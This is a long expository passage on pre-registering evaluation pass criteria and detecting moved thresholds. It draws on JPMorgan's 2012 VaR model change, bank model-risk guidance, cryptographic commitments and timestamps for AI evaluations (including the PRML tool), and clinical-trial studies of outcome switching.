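The bank's model reviewers approved the model knowing that it ran on a series of spreadsheets into which staff copied data by hand. They did so on the understanding that the investment office would automate the process, which it never did. They also accepted limited back-testing. The task force found some evidence that the reviewers rushed under pressure from the investment office, and that this may have made them more willing to overlook the model's flaws.

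One spreadsheet also contained an arithmetic error. It was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. The sum is twice the average, so each change looked half as large as it was. The task force thought this had probably lowered the VaR, but could not say by exactly how much.

The change was retroactive, even if the bank had good reasons for it, because the people pressing for approval knew that the office was over its limit and that the new model would lower its measured risk. In its defence, the bank could point out that work on the new model had begun in 2011, before the breach. It could add that the traders had thought for some time that the old model overstated their risk, and that new capital rules gave the bank another reason to replace it. All this may be true, and a bank should replace a model that overstates risk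 as well as one that understates it.

The net face value of the portfolio's contracts grew after the change, from about $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion by the end of March. The portfolio eventually lost at least $6.2 billion. In April the bank reported that the investment office's VaR had averaged $67 million in the first quarter. In May it went back to the old model and restated the average as $129 million.

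The breach of the limit gave the bank a reason to ask what the traders were doing, and the new model removed that reason. The new model did not cause the trades, and a VaR that had stayed at $132 million would not have predicted a loss of billions either. A one-day VaR estimates the loss on a fairly ordinary bad day, and this portfolio was too large for the bank to sell in a day.

In 2011, nine months before the breach, the Federal Reserve and OCC warned that a model's users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. A trading office will find errors that make its VaR too high, because those errors limit the positions it can take, but someone else has to find the errors that make its VaR too low.

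### How banks control changes

Change control is the procedures a bank follows before it alters a model. It starts with an inventory of the bank's models. Under the 2011 guidance, the inventory should include each model's purpose, any restrictions on its use, the people responsible, the date of the last update, any exceptions to policy, and the dates of completed and planned validations. A variant that needs its own validation gets a separate entry, with a cross-reference to the original. Without an inventory, a bank could use one version of a model for its limits and another for its accounts, with no single record of both.

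The guidance also recommends that only approved people be able to alter the code, and that the bank log every change so that auditors can check it. A spreadsheet that staff update by hand can hardly meet this standard, and the guidance warns that such tools are particularly prone to errors.

Independent staff validate a material change before the bank uses it. The bank should also test the old and new models side by side, comparing both sets of predictions with actual outcomes. The regulators advised that if the new model does no better, it probably needs more changes before it replaces the old one.

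JPMorgan could have learned a good deal within weeks by running the old and new models in parallel. Losses should exceed a 95 per cent VaR on one day in twenty. If the old model's figure of $132 million was correct and results followed the normal curve, losses would have exceeded the new model's figure of $66 million on about one day in five. Over 40 trading days, the bank could expect losses above $66 million on two days if the new model was right and on about eight if the old one was.

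The comparison is informative only if the bank keeps the old model's limit in force while both models run. The bank should also decide beforehand how long to run them and what result would favour the new one, so that it cannot stop when the new model is ahead.

Large banks have hundreds of models or more, and fully validating every small edit would take validators years. Banks therefore sort models and changes into tiers by materiality, meaning how much depends on them. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority included this expectation in supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. Banks within its scope keep a model inventory, assign each model to a tier by materiality and complexity, and make a named senior manager responsible for the framework.

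Sorting changes into tiers lets someone avoid the harder review by calling a change minor. The European Commission's Delegated Regulation 529/2014 addressed this by setting numerical thresholds for material changes to the models that banks use to calculate capital requirements. As adopted in 2014, it required a bank to get its supervisor's permission for a change to a credit model that lowered the bank's total risk-weighted assets for credit risk by at least 1.5 per cent, or the part covered by the model by at least 15 per cent. Risk-weighted assets are loans and investments adjusted for risk, and capital requirements are a percentage of them. If the part covered by the model fell by at least 5 per cent, the bank had to notify the supervisor before making the change. It could report smaller changes afterwards, unless they were of a type the regulation listed separately.

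Suppose a mortgage model covers €20 billion of a bank's €100 billion in risk-weighted assets, and a revision to the model reduces that €20 billion to €18.4 billion. The bank needs permission because its total has fallen by 1.6 per cent, even though the amount covered by the model has fallen by only 8 per cent.

These numerical tests apply only when a change lowers the requirement, so a revision that raised the mortgage figure by €1.6 billion would not trigger them. Loosening therefore gets closer scrutiny than tightening, which makes sense when the bank proposing the change profits from a lower requirement. The regulation also forbids banks to split one material change into several smaller ones. Without that rule, a bank could reduce a model's figure by 18 per cent through five revisions of 4 per cent, each below the 5 per cent mark. A 2015 amendment extended the regulation to models of market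 losses like JPMorgan's. Under any such test, a bank would struggle to present a change that halved measured risk as minor.

Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission governs which records securities brokers must keep. For many years, brokers had to store electronic records in a form that nobody could overwrite or erase. Since a 2022 amendment, they can instead use a system with an audit trail, much like the one that Part 11 requires for clinical trials. The amended rule also explicitly requires brokers to be able to recreate the original record, and an inspector can ask to see it as it stood before a change.

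Most of these procedures control changes to the model, but the threshold may be recorded elsewhere. If it is in the bank's model risk policy, the 2011 guidance called for the board or its delegates to approve the policy and review it every year. If it is only in a validation report, the next report can contain a different number, and a log of code changes will not record the difference.

### From "predetermined" to "established" thresholds

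The American guidance directly addresses the thresholds that banks set for themselves. Bankers call the 2011 version SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve letter that accompanied it. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text is shorter, and its wording on thresholds is weaker in several places.

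| Point | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold | "predetermined thresholds of acceptability" | "established performance thresholds" |
| If results stay outside it | Adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping the model "is warranted" | The same steps "may be warranted" |
| Adjustments and recalibration | Conservative, and subject to independent review | No equivalent sentence in the section on validation |
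| Periodic review | At least once a year | Frequency depends on the model and how the bank uses it |
| Expected readers | All banks that the two agencies supervised, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |

The word "predetermined" in the 2011 text implies that a bank sets its threshold before it compares the model with the outcomes. "Established" is less clear, because a threshold must exist before anyone can find results outside it, but a bank could establish it when most of the year's defaults are already known.

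Even the older wording fell well short of preregistration. It appears in a sentence about what to do when a model performs badly, which does not require the bank to date the threshold, file it with anyone or explain a later change. The independent review applied to adjustments of the model. Elsewhere in the same guidance, the regulators noted that a bank can set thresholds for acceptable error during validation by analysing how outcomes are distributed around the predictions. This is reasonable if the bank uses past outcomes to set a limit for future ones. But the text did not rule out setting the limit and testing the model with the same outcomes, so a validator could set a limit that allowed whatever errors the model had already made.

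Both versions are also imprecise about when a model needs attention. The 2011 version required it if results "consistently" fell outside the threshold, and the 2026 version if the deviations were "persistent". In the credit example, a bank with a limit of 230 defaults could accept 240 one year and 245 the next without changing its threshold, by arguing that two years are too few to show a pattern. The Basel table avoids this problem by specifying how many exceptions trigger each consequence.

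FDIC's *Model Risk Management* (2025), an examination module issued six months before the new guidance, was more specific about consequences. It listed thresholds or targets for a model's accuracy, together with the actions required if performance deteriorates. A bank that writes down both has most of a pass criterion, but it still needs to date the document and include a rule for changing it.

The agencies also changed the consequences of ignoring the guidance. SR 11-7 was not law, but it set out supervisory expectations that examiners could hold a bank to. According to the Federal Reserve, SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and a bank will not receive supervisory criticism for failing to comply with it. A footnote still allows for action over violations of law, or over unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner who found that a bank had moved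 a threshold after a failure would therefore have to show that the practice was unsafe rather than simply cite the guidance.

The agencies' case for the looser text is that a practice which suits one bank may be ineffective at another, and that banks should concentrate on the models that matter most. A small lender may learn little from validating a minor model every year just to comply with a supervisory letter. The new guidance also keeps the principle of effective challenge, which means critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing in the bank to get a model changed. Where a bank has such experts, they can object to a convenient new threshold whether or not the guidance contains the word "predetermined". However, JPMorgan approved the new VaR model in 2012 even though it had model reviewers and SR 11-7 was already in force.

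SR 26-2 does not apply to generative AI, which produces text or images, or to agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies describe both as new and rapidly changing. Other forms of AI are still covered, so a bank that scores loan applicants with a conventional machine-learning model can use the guidance to decide how to test it. If the bank has a language model read the applications instead, it has to rely on its own general rules for managing risk, even though the decision about the applicant may be the same. The OCC wrote in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, that the agencies planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

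## Proving that a criterion was recorded first

An ethics committee holds a dated copy of a trial protocol, and the Basel Committee publishes its back-testing limits. Often no outsider holds a copy of an AI developer's pass criterion, and a date the developer types in its own file doesn't prove when the criterion was written. Cryptography can partly fill this gap by letting the developer show that a particular text existed by a particular time, while keeping the text secret until after the test.

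### Sealing a criterion with a hash

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces 256 bits, which people normally write as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and the smallest change gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct a file from its hash or to find two files with the same hash. A developer can therefore commit to a criterion in five steps:

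1. It writes the whole pass criterion in a file.
2. It adds a long random value to the file.
3. It computes the file's SHA-256 hash and publishes the hash.
4. It runs the test.
5. It publishes the file, and anyone can hash it and compare the result with the hash from step 3.

The project page for falsify, a free program for recording evaluation criteria, gives the example of a file that sets an accuracy threshold of 0.85 and has a hash beginning 9cb2a71b. If someone changes the threshold to 0.80, the new hash begins 77559d46 and the program reports tampering, even though the model's accuracy of 0.934 passes both thresholds.

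The random value stops people from guessing the criterion. If the developer hashed a file containing only a limit, a whole number from 0 to 100, anyone could hash all 101 possibilities in a fraction of a second and see which one matched. A longer file can be guessed the same way if its wording is predictable. A standard form with three blanks, each with 100 possible entries, has only a million versions. A limit may not be worth hiding, but the same method could reveal which of 50 known toxins a question is about. A random value of 128 bits has about 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities, which would take about 10^19 years to try at a trillion guesses a second.

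The developer can reveal its limits and keep its questions secret by hashing the parts separately, but each part then needs its own random value. *draft-reilly-sentinel-protocol-02*, a proposal for an internet standard, made this change in its latest revision. The developer also has to keep the exact file, because if a text editor silently changes the line endings, the hash will no longer match and an honest developer will appear to have cheated.

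### Why the hash function matters

If a developer can prepare two different files with the same hash, it can publish the hash and later reveal whichever file suits the result. Finding such a pair takes about 2^(n/2) attempts if the hash function produces n bits and has no design flaws. For SHA-256 that would be 2^128 attempts, far more than anyone could make. MD5, an older function, produces only 128 bits, so even without design flaws it would take about 2^64 attempts, or seven months at a trillion a second. Its flaws make the task much easier.

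In November 2007, Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger announced in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections* (2007) that they had correctly predicted the winner using a Sony PlayStation 3. They published the MD5 hash of their prediction but kept the prediction itself secret, saying they did not want to influence voters. The blog post *2008 election correctly predicted* (2007) explains that they had made 12 documents with the same hash, each naming a different person, so they could have produced a matching prediction whoever won.

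The method takes files with different contents and calculates blocks of random-looking data that, when added to the files, give them the same hash. One critic thought the trick exposed a weakness in PDF files, which can hide such data, rather than in MD5. De Weger replied that Word documents or any other format with room for a few random blocks would have worked just as well. The researchers had also made two different Windows programs with the same MD5 hash, and in *PlayStation 3 predicts next US president*, de Weger (2007) wrote that this was possible for any two programs. A sealed criterion could be a convenient place for such data, because readers expect it to contain a random value.

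The attack requires the developer to prepare both files before publishing the hash. A developer that honestly hashed one file with MD5 and then got a bad result could not make a second file to match. But a reader who sees only an MD5 hash cannot tell whether the developer had prepared a second file.

Xun (2026), in *Located but Not Releasable*, used MD5 to preregister experiments on a small language model that did not use causal information it had represented internally. Xun hashed every threshold in advance, along with the sentences to publish for each possible outcome, and kept the hashes in an append-only log, whose old entries cannot be changed. Two different texts can be constructed to have the same MD5 hash, so the hashes alone cannot rule out an alternative set of criteria, but nothing suggests that there was one. One main experiment failed three of its five criteria. In the next,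 a figure that had to fall to 0.08 or below fell only to 0.264, and Xun reported another failure. Somebody with looser criteria in reserve would presumably have used them. SHA-256 would have removed the doubt with no extra work, but readers would still have to trust Xun about the order of the log, because Xun kept it.

### Adding a clock

A hash shows that a file has not changed, but not when it was written, so the developer needs someone else to date it. *RFC 3161* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) sets out a standard format for requesting a timestamp from an independent authority. The developer sends only the hash, so the authority never sees the criterion. The authority signs the hash together with the time, and anyone with its public key can check the signature. Readers have to trust that the authority is honest, that its clock is right and that nobody has stolen its signing key.

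A public append-only log makes backdating harder to hide. Its operator usually arranges the entries in a Merkle tree, hashing each entry and then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one hash, the root, is left. Changing or removing any entry would change the root, which the operator signs and publishes at intervals. To prove that its entry is in the log, a developer supplies one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree, and the reader uses them to recompute the root and check it against the published one. In a log of a million entries, the proof needs 20 hashes. An operator could still show different logs to different people, so outsiders need to save and compare the roots they receive.

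Bitcoin provides a log that no single organisation controls. About every ten minutes, its users add a block of transactions that includes the hash of the previous block. Carlisle used Bitcoin to timestamp clinical trial protocols in 2014. A free service called OpenTimestamps now gathers many people's hashes and anchors them together in a block. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (2026) used OpenTimestamps alongside a commercial timestamp authority. Each hash went to three OpenTimestamps servers, and 71 of the 76 proofs reached the Bitcoin ledger.

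When a test takes only minutes, its results can arrive before the Bitcoin block that timestamps the plan. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026), the researchers hashed the plan for each step and anchored the hash in Bitcoin. For three steps, the block came between 5 and 22 minutes after the first results. They disclose that only their own logs show that these plans came first. They could have avoided this by waiting for each block before starting the step, or by also getting an RFC 3161 timestamp, which takes seconds.

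A research registry can also provide the date. For *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026), a study of anomaly detection methods, the researchers registered hashes of their files with OSF, an online registry, four times between 13 and 16 October 2026. The entries stayed private until the first version of the paper appeared. Readers can now check the released plan against the hash from 13 October. Between registrations, the researchers saved amendments in a private repository, so the timing of those changes depends on their own records.

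### Why version history is weak evidence

Many researchers point to their version history instead. Git, the most widely used version-control system, stores each saved version of a project, called a commit, with a date and an identifier computed from its contents and the previous commit, so altering an old commit changes every later identifier. But the owner of the repository can rebuild the entire history in seconds and give it any dates, because Git takes the dates from the owner's computer. Someone who first sees the repository after the results are out cannot tell a rebuilt history from the original. A signed tag, which attaches a digital signature to a chosen commit, prevents other people from forging it, but the owner can sign a new one later and backdate it.

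*LuthorSQL* (2026), on a model that turns questions into database queries, lists the commit times for its registrations and results. The researchers committed the registration for one round of tuning at 18:42 and had the first result at 18:47. They committed another experiment's registration and results together, so the history does not show which came first. They hashed the registrations with SHA-256, but they acknowledge that the commit times are their own records and promise to use an external registry in future.

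Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, goes further to protect the plan within the repository. Zhang writes the file's SHA-256 hash in its header and tags the commit. At every commit, software recomputes the hash and rejects the change if the result doesn't match the header. Zhang wanted to make quiet changes to the criteria impossible, not just discourage them. The check catches careless edits, but someone can get past it by also updating the hash in the header. The edit would then appear in the repository's history, unless the owner rewrote the history too.

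Version history is much stronger evidence once an outsider has a copy. If a developer publishes its repository before the test and other people download it, the developer cannot rewrite the history without contradicting those copies. The developer can also send the latest commit's identifier to a timestamp authority, which shows that the commit and the history before it existed by that time.

### Sealing several plans

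A genuine timestamp shows only that a file existed by a certain time. A developer could seal three plans for the 100-question test, with limits of 20, 22 and 25, and after the test reveal only one whose limit the model met. This would help the model as much as choosing among the three limits after seeing the score. The developer could even seal 101 plans, one for each limit from 0 to 100. A timestamp authority signs whatever hashes it receives and has no reason to check how many concern the same test.

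To stop a developer from sealing several plans and revealing only the one that suits its results, a public registry can number each developer's entries consecutively and require every entry to name the test and the model openly, even if the rest is sealed. Readers who see entries 14, 15 and 16 for the same test can then ask for all three. The registry also needs rules for deciding which plan counts, for example that the earliest entry applies unless the developer files an amendment, and that a plan the developer never opens counts as a fail. Under these rules, plans sealed anywhere else have no effect. The registry also has to check identities, because otherwise a developer could register its spare plans through another company.

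### Running the test in secret first

A developer can also run the test privately, choose a limit that the model meets, seal the plan, and run the test again for the record. Signed evidence from the official run would help show that it followed the plan. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) proposes that a program observe each experiment without altering it and produce a signed statement tying the reported scores to hashes of the code, settings and output, and to a fingerprint of the hardware. If the settings included the hash of the sealed plan, readers could connect the run to the plan.

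A developer can show that it ran an evaluation after sealing the plan if the plan makes the run depend on something nobody could have known at the time of sealing. For example, the developer might seal 500 questions and promise to use the 100 that a future Bitcoin block selects. It could not know which 100 to run until the block appeared.

This proves that the official run came after the plan, but not that it was the first run. Suppose the developer had already run the model on all 500 questions in secret, and it answered 110 correctly, or 22 per cent. If the developer then set the limit at 30, the model would pass with about 98 per cent of the possible selections of questions. No record of the official run would reveal the earlier one.

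The stronger remedy is for someone else to hold the questions, because the developer cannot run a test it has never had. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) proposes a way to keep the questions from the developer when the developer also wants to protect its model. The evaluator writes the questions and code using a mock interface. The test then runs in a hardware-protected environment that keeps the test secret from the developer and the model secret from the evaluator. The developer could still estimate the score with similar questions of its own, so the evaluator, or someone else who gains nothing from a pass, should set the threshold. Registering the threshold before the model exists also works.

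### Abandoning runs that go badly

Tests of AI models often break down for ordinary reasons, which gives a developer an excuse to abandon a run that is going badly. With a limit of 13 on the 100-question test, a model with a true rate of 20 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of passing a single run. A developer that could start ten independent runs and report the failed ones as crashes would raise that chance to about 38 per cent. The plan counts a second void run as a fail, but outsiders can enforce this only if they know how many runs the developer started.

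Ghosh and colleagues ask evaluators to report how each run departed from the plan, with a timestamp and a reason, but a developer could leave out an entire run. It is safer for a third party to run the test and publish a record of every run it starts. The error budget in the protocol by Ning and colleagues depends on such a record.

The third party can make mistakes or favour a client, so it should commit to its own materials too. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) describes a platform that keeps test writers' questions secret but makes the hashes public. While a test is in use, reviewers see small random parts of it as images, compare them with the hash and rerun the scoring. After retiring the test, the platform publishes the questions, logs and model responses so that anyone can repeat the checks. A test of hazardous knowledge can't be published in full, so only trusted reviewers could check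 it.

### PRML

PRML (Pre-Registered ML Manifest), created by Cüneyt Öztürk, combines several of these tools for AI evaluations. Before a test, the evaluator fills in nine fields in a file, including the metric, the threshold, whether the score has to be above or below it, and a hash of the test data. PRML's main implementation, a program called falsify, puts the file into a standard form and hashes it with SHA-256. The evaluator can then get an RFC 3161 timestamp and an entry in Rekor, a public Merkle-tree log. After the test, anyone can check the file offline, and the result is PASS, FAIL or TAMPERED.

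Öztürk writes on Manifund that PRML "proves the bar was locked first" but does not prove that a result is correct. Even the first claim needs other evidence, because a receipt does not show that the run happened after the timestamp, according to falsify's own documentation. The program also accepts the score from whoever ran the test without checking it. Öztürk called the missing link between plan and run the main technical gap and asked for $13,000 to close it. Later versions have commands for linking a run, but the documentation still includes the warning about timing. It also includes the limitation that PRML cannot judge whether the threshold was the right one. Another limitation, described on falsify's page for the JavaScript version, is that someone can register many claims and publish only the favourable ones.

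The nine fields also leave out much of a pass criterion. In the example of the model that scored 23, PRML would expose a raised limit, and the hash of the test data would expose the removal of four questions. But no required field covers who marks the answers, how many attempts the model gets, whether "model" includes the safety filter, or what happens if the model fails. The evaluator would have to specify these in a longer plan and seal that plan too.

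PRML's standard form is a possible weak point. It lets two programs compute the same hash for the same criterion, whatever the order of the fields. But if two different criteria had the same standard form, they would also have the same hash, and SHA-256 could not prevent this. Four versions of the software, in four programming languages, agree on all 21 published test cases. The documentation calls them independent, but Öztürk points out that he wrote all four in *independent cryptographic review of prml*, a Manifund appeal for $6,000 to pay an outside reviewer. The reviewer would try, among other things, to make one sealed commitment open as two different criteria.

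Öztürk writes on Manifund that the strongest objection he has heard came from an assurance firm, which told him that its managed assessment plan already fixes the criteria before testing. If the firm is independent, holds the questions and runs the test itself, it also prevents most of the attacks that a timestamp doesn't, and a hash adds little for anyone who trusts the firm. But the client pays the firm, and if both would welcome a pass, they could revise the plan together. A hash published beforehand would make that harder to hide.

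Outsiders can rarely see such plans. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a government testing programme, asks participants to publish their pass thresholds. Öztürk read its 29 published case studies and found that only three let a reader work out the rule separating good results from bad ones. He did the count himself and has an interest in the answer, but he has published how he classified each document so that others can dispute it. Participants could fix the gap he found by printing their criteria. His count is not evidence that readers would also want cryptographic proof of when the criteria were recorded.

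There is little sign so far of demand for that proof. In May 2026, PRML missed a public target of attracting three outside contributors in 14 days; it attracted none. Öztürk has since promised to stop developing it unless at least one of three things happens by 1 February 2027: someone requires a PRML receipt before accepting an evaluation, a paying client uses PRML, or another testing tool includes it as an option. Originally, the deadline was 1 December 2026 and only adoption by another tool counted. Öztürk announced both changes, which make the test easier to pass, in a dated correction on the same page.

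## Finding changes that were not declared

Öztürk announced his change of deadline, but researchers who change the main outcome of a clinical trial hardly ever do. A reader can still discover the change by comparing old versions of the plan with each other, or the plan with the report. If no plan survives, the results sometimes contain traces of a moved cut-off, but these are much weaker evidence.

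### Reading every version of the record

Germany's trial registry, like ClinicalTrials.gov, keeps old versions of its entries. Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, used these versions to follow 1,746 randomised trials that German university medical centres completed between 2009 and 2017 and that had published results. Software downloaded every version of each entry, and two reviewers compared the main outcome listed when the first patient joined, when the trial ended, when the paper came out, and in the latest version. For a random sample of 292 trials, reviewers also compared the latest entry with the paper.

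A change was major if the researchers added or dropped a main outcome, or swapped one with a secondary outcome. A change of detail, such as measuring after 48 hours instead of 24, was minor. Minor changes can still decide a result. In the antibiotic trial, moving the cure date from day 14 to day 28 would count as minor.

| Where the main outcome changed | Trials examined | Any change | Major change |
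|---|---|---|---|
| Between versions of the registry entry | 1,746 | 393 (23%) | 142 (8%) |
| Between the latest entry and the paper | 292 | 120 (41%) | 54 (18%) |
| Only between versions, while the latest entry matches the paper | 292 | 41 (14%) | 13 (4%) |
| At any point after the trial began | 292 | 161 (55%) | 67 (23%) |

Comparing each paper only with the latest registry entry would have missed 41 of the 161 changed trials, about a quarter. The latest entry may also be newer than the paper. In 131 of the 1,746 trials, the main outcome in the registry changed after the paper came out, and 36 of those changes were major.

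Only 2 of the 161 papers mentioned the change. One said that some of the main outcomes would appear in a separate paper, and the other called its new outcome a "more sensitive and direct measurement".

Judging whether two descriptions mean the same thing is harder than it sounds. Holst and colleagues measured how well their reviewers agreed with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

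κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The reviewers' kappa was 0.81 for comparisons between registry versions, but only 0.46 for comparisons between registry and paper. If two reviewers answered only "changed" or "unchanged", and each found a change in 41 per cent of trials, they would agree on 51.6 per cent by chance, and a kappa of 0.46 would mean that they agreed on about 74 per cent. The reviewers settled their disagreements by discussion. The disagreements arose partly because 48 of the 292 papers did not identify a main outcome. Leaving those papers out did not alter the main findings.

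The 55 per cent can't be read as a rate of cheating, because Holst and colleagues did not know when each trial locked its database and so could not tell which changes came after someone had seen the results. Industry sponsors changed the registry entry in 47 per cent of their trials, compared with 14 per cent for other sponsors, possibly because companies keep their entries up to date. If so, an auditor who only counted edits would penalise the most careful record-keepers.

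The study also does not measure changes to thresholds. The reviewers ignored changes to the statistical analysis, such as which patients it included, which test it used and how it handled missing data. They would presumably have recorded no change if a sponsor had widened its non-inferiority margin from 7 to 10 points and altered nothing else.

### Comparing the report with the plan

Many researchers have compared papers with registry entries without reading the version history. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) collects their results. One systematic review of 27 such studies found that a median of 31 per cent of trials had a discrepancy in the main outcome. A later review of 89 articles found a share of about a third (95 per cent confidence interval 29 to 37 per cent). The figures from single studies vary much more widely, largely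 because researchers disagree about what counts as a discrepancy.

It is less clear whether the changes help the researchers who make them. In a 2009 study, 19 of the 23 discrepancies that could be judged favoured a statistically significant result, as did 54 of 82 in a study of leading journals. Ramagopalan, Skingsley and colleagues (2015) found in *Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* that trials whose main outcome changed after completion were more likely to report a significant main outcome. That association could also arise if researchers who manage their data well both update their registry entries and run better trials.

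Other studies found little or no bias. Reviewers looked for the plans of 600 trials included in Cochrane reviews, which combine the evidence on a treatment, and found them for only 123. They judged that 110 of these had no risk of biased reporting of the main outcome and six had a high risk. The other 477 trials may have been more biased, because researchers who make their plans easy to find may also be more likely to follow them.

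The COMPare project also asked journals to correct the record. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each paper with a protocol from before the trial began, or with the registry entry if there was no such protocol. Although they counted openly declared changes as correct reporting, 58 of the 67 trials needed a correction. The papers correctly reported 76 per cent of the planned main outcomes and 55 per cent of the secondary ones, and added an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes per trial.

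The share of trials that needed a correction, 87 per cent, is far higher than the figures of Holst and colleagues because it includes secondary and added outcomes. Thirteen of the 67 trials (19 per cent) failed to report at least one planned main outcome, which is close to the 18 per cent of German trials whose paper differed from the latest entry in a major way.

The team sent a letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23.

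| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2, as online comments |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16, after an average of 150 days |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |

Editors at *Annals* answered that prespecification is "not an altar at which to worship" and that plans can turn out to be wrong. That is a fair reason to change a plan, but the letters complained only that the papers had not declared the changes. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal* said that they lacked the space to print every planned outcome, although both had printed unplanned ones. The *New England Journal* also told Goldacre and colleagues that interested readers could compare the documents themselves. The comparison had taken the team one to seven hours per trial.

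Even a careful reader can easily miss a change, as one exchange about a hepatitis C trial shows. The trial had planned to report how many patients were free of the virus four weeks after treatment ended. The *New England Journal* insisted that the paper did report this and pointed to a table with a column for week 4, but that column referred to the fourth week of a 12-week treatment. Because both outcomes involve four weeks, only someone who knew the field would see that they differ.

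The team published its coding of every outcome during the project, so the authors and editors it criticised could check the work. Of the 756 discrepancies, it learned that two were its own mistakes. In both cases, the paper had reported the outcome in its text using different words. More errors may remain, since the people who could find them had little reason to check every sheet.

Detecting a change also requires a plan specific enough to compare with the paper. Stoll, Lindner and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications*, compared 87 registry entries from early in the pandemic with 116 preprints and journal articles. In 41 of the 116 pairs, the registry entry did not specify both how and when the outcome would be measured, so nobody could tell whether the paper had followed it. Of the 75 pairs they could judge, 35 contained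 a discrepancy. Of the 45 changed outcomes, eight favoured the trial's reported result, eight did not, and 29 could not be classified.

The raters in that study agreed on 93 per cent of their judgements about consistency, after setting aside the outcomes that were too vague to compare. Much of the disagreement between reviewers in other studies may therefore come from vague plans.

A vague plan can hide a large change. Researchers reanalysed a trial using eight definitions of "bleeding". According to Prieto and colleagues, the treatment reduced the odds of bleeding by 77 per cent under one definition and by 6 per cent under another, and the P-values ranged from below 0.001 to 0.89. If the plan had said only "bleeding", any of the eight definitions would have matched it.

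### Thresholds that nobody registered

The most direct evidence about moved thresholds comes from the margins of non-inferiority trials. For *Comparison of non-inferiority margins reported in protocols and publications* (2015), Dekkers, Cevallos and colleagues obtained confidential protocols submitted to ethics committees in Bern, Geneva and Leiden between 2001 and 2005. They found published papers for 54 of the trials.

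The margin was the same in the protocol and the paper for 43 of the 54 trials. It differed in five, and in four of those the published margin was wider. Another five papers gave no margin, and one protocol had none. Dekkers and colleagues applied the original margin to the five trials where it had changed, and all five still passed.

So some margins had been loosened, but none of those that could be checked had made a failing drug pass. Such a reversal could be ruled out in only 49 trials, so the true rate could still be as high as 6 per cent. The 49 were the trials with a margin in both the protocol and the paper, plus one whose published confidence interval lay within the protocol's margin. In four of the trials that omitted the margin, the paper also lacked the confidence interval, so the conclusion could not be tested. The study also took the latest amendment as the correct margin, so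 it would not have detected a sponsor that amended the margin after learning something about the results.

Ordinary readers could not have repeated even this check, because only 29 of the 54 trials were in a public registry and only one entry gave the margin. According to a later study of the same question, *Reporting of Non-inferiority Trials in ClinicalTrials.gov and Corresponding Publications* (Gopal, Desai and colleagues, 2015) found a margin at first registration in 2.6 per cent of the trials it examined, which were published between 2012 and 2014.

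That later study, *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov* by Reinaud, Mavoungou and colleagues (2025), followed 266 trials completed between 2010 and 2015. Eight gave the margin at registration, 11 added it while patients were joining, 20 added it after the main data were complete, and 227 never registered it. Yet 94 per cent of the published papers stated a margin. For almost all of these trials, readers could not tell when the researchers had chosen the margin they reported.

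Only five trials gave a margin both at registration and in the paper, and all five margins matched. Of the 63 trials that gave a margin both in the results posted on the registry and in the paper, 62 gave the same margin in each. This is weak evidence that the margins were not changed, because researchers write both documents after they know the results.

Those two documents agreed much less often on which patients to include in the analysis. Of the 103 trials that posted this information with their results, only 66 used the same group of patients in the paper. The choice of patients can change the verdict, so changing the group may be a more common way of altering the criterion than moving the margin.

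Registration has improved slowly. Of the 327 trials that first appeared on ClinicalTrials.gov between January 2022 and June 2023, 30 (9 per cent) gave the margin. Reinaud and colleagues want the registry to make the margin a required field, because otherwise most researchers will keep leaving it out.

### Results bunched just past the threshold

If there is no plan to check against, an auditor can look at where the results fall relative to the threshold. If people adjust scores or thresholds to get a pass, there will be too many narrow passes and too few narrow failures. The simplest check is the caliper test, which uses only the results in a thin band around the threshold. The political scientists Alan Gerber and Neil Malhotra applied it in 2008 to the significance threshold in their field's journals.

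Suppose an auditor collects the results of many tests that each have 100 questions and a limit of 20, and keeps only scores from 18 to 21. Scores of 18 and 19 pass, while 20 and 21 fail. A model that scored 19 could easily have scored 20, so honest results should fall on the two sides about equally often. If 15 of 20 scores in the band are passes, the probability of a split at least that uneven in favour of passing is

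[C(20, 15) + C(20, 16) + … + C(20, 20)] / 2^20 = 2.1 per cent.

When limits differ between tests, the auditor can use each score's distance from its own published limit. This also catches limits that somebody moved to just above the score.

The test needs a lot of data. If people turn one in three narrow failures into passes, two-thirds of the scores in the band will be passes. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that, the auditor needs about 60 results in the band. If one result in ten falls there, the auditor needs about 600 evaluations in total. A developer that tests a dozen models a year might have one or two results in the band, so an auditor can use the method to study a whole industry but can learn almost nothing from it about a single company.

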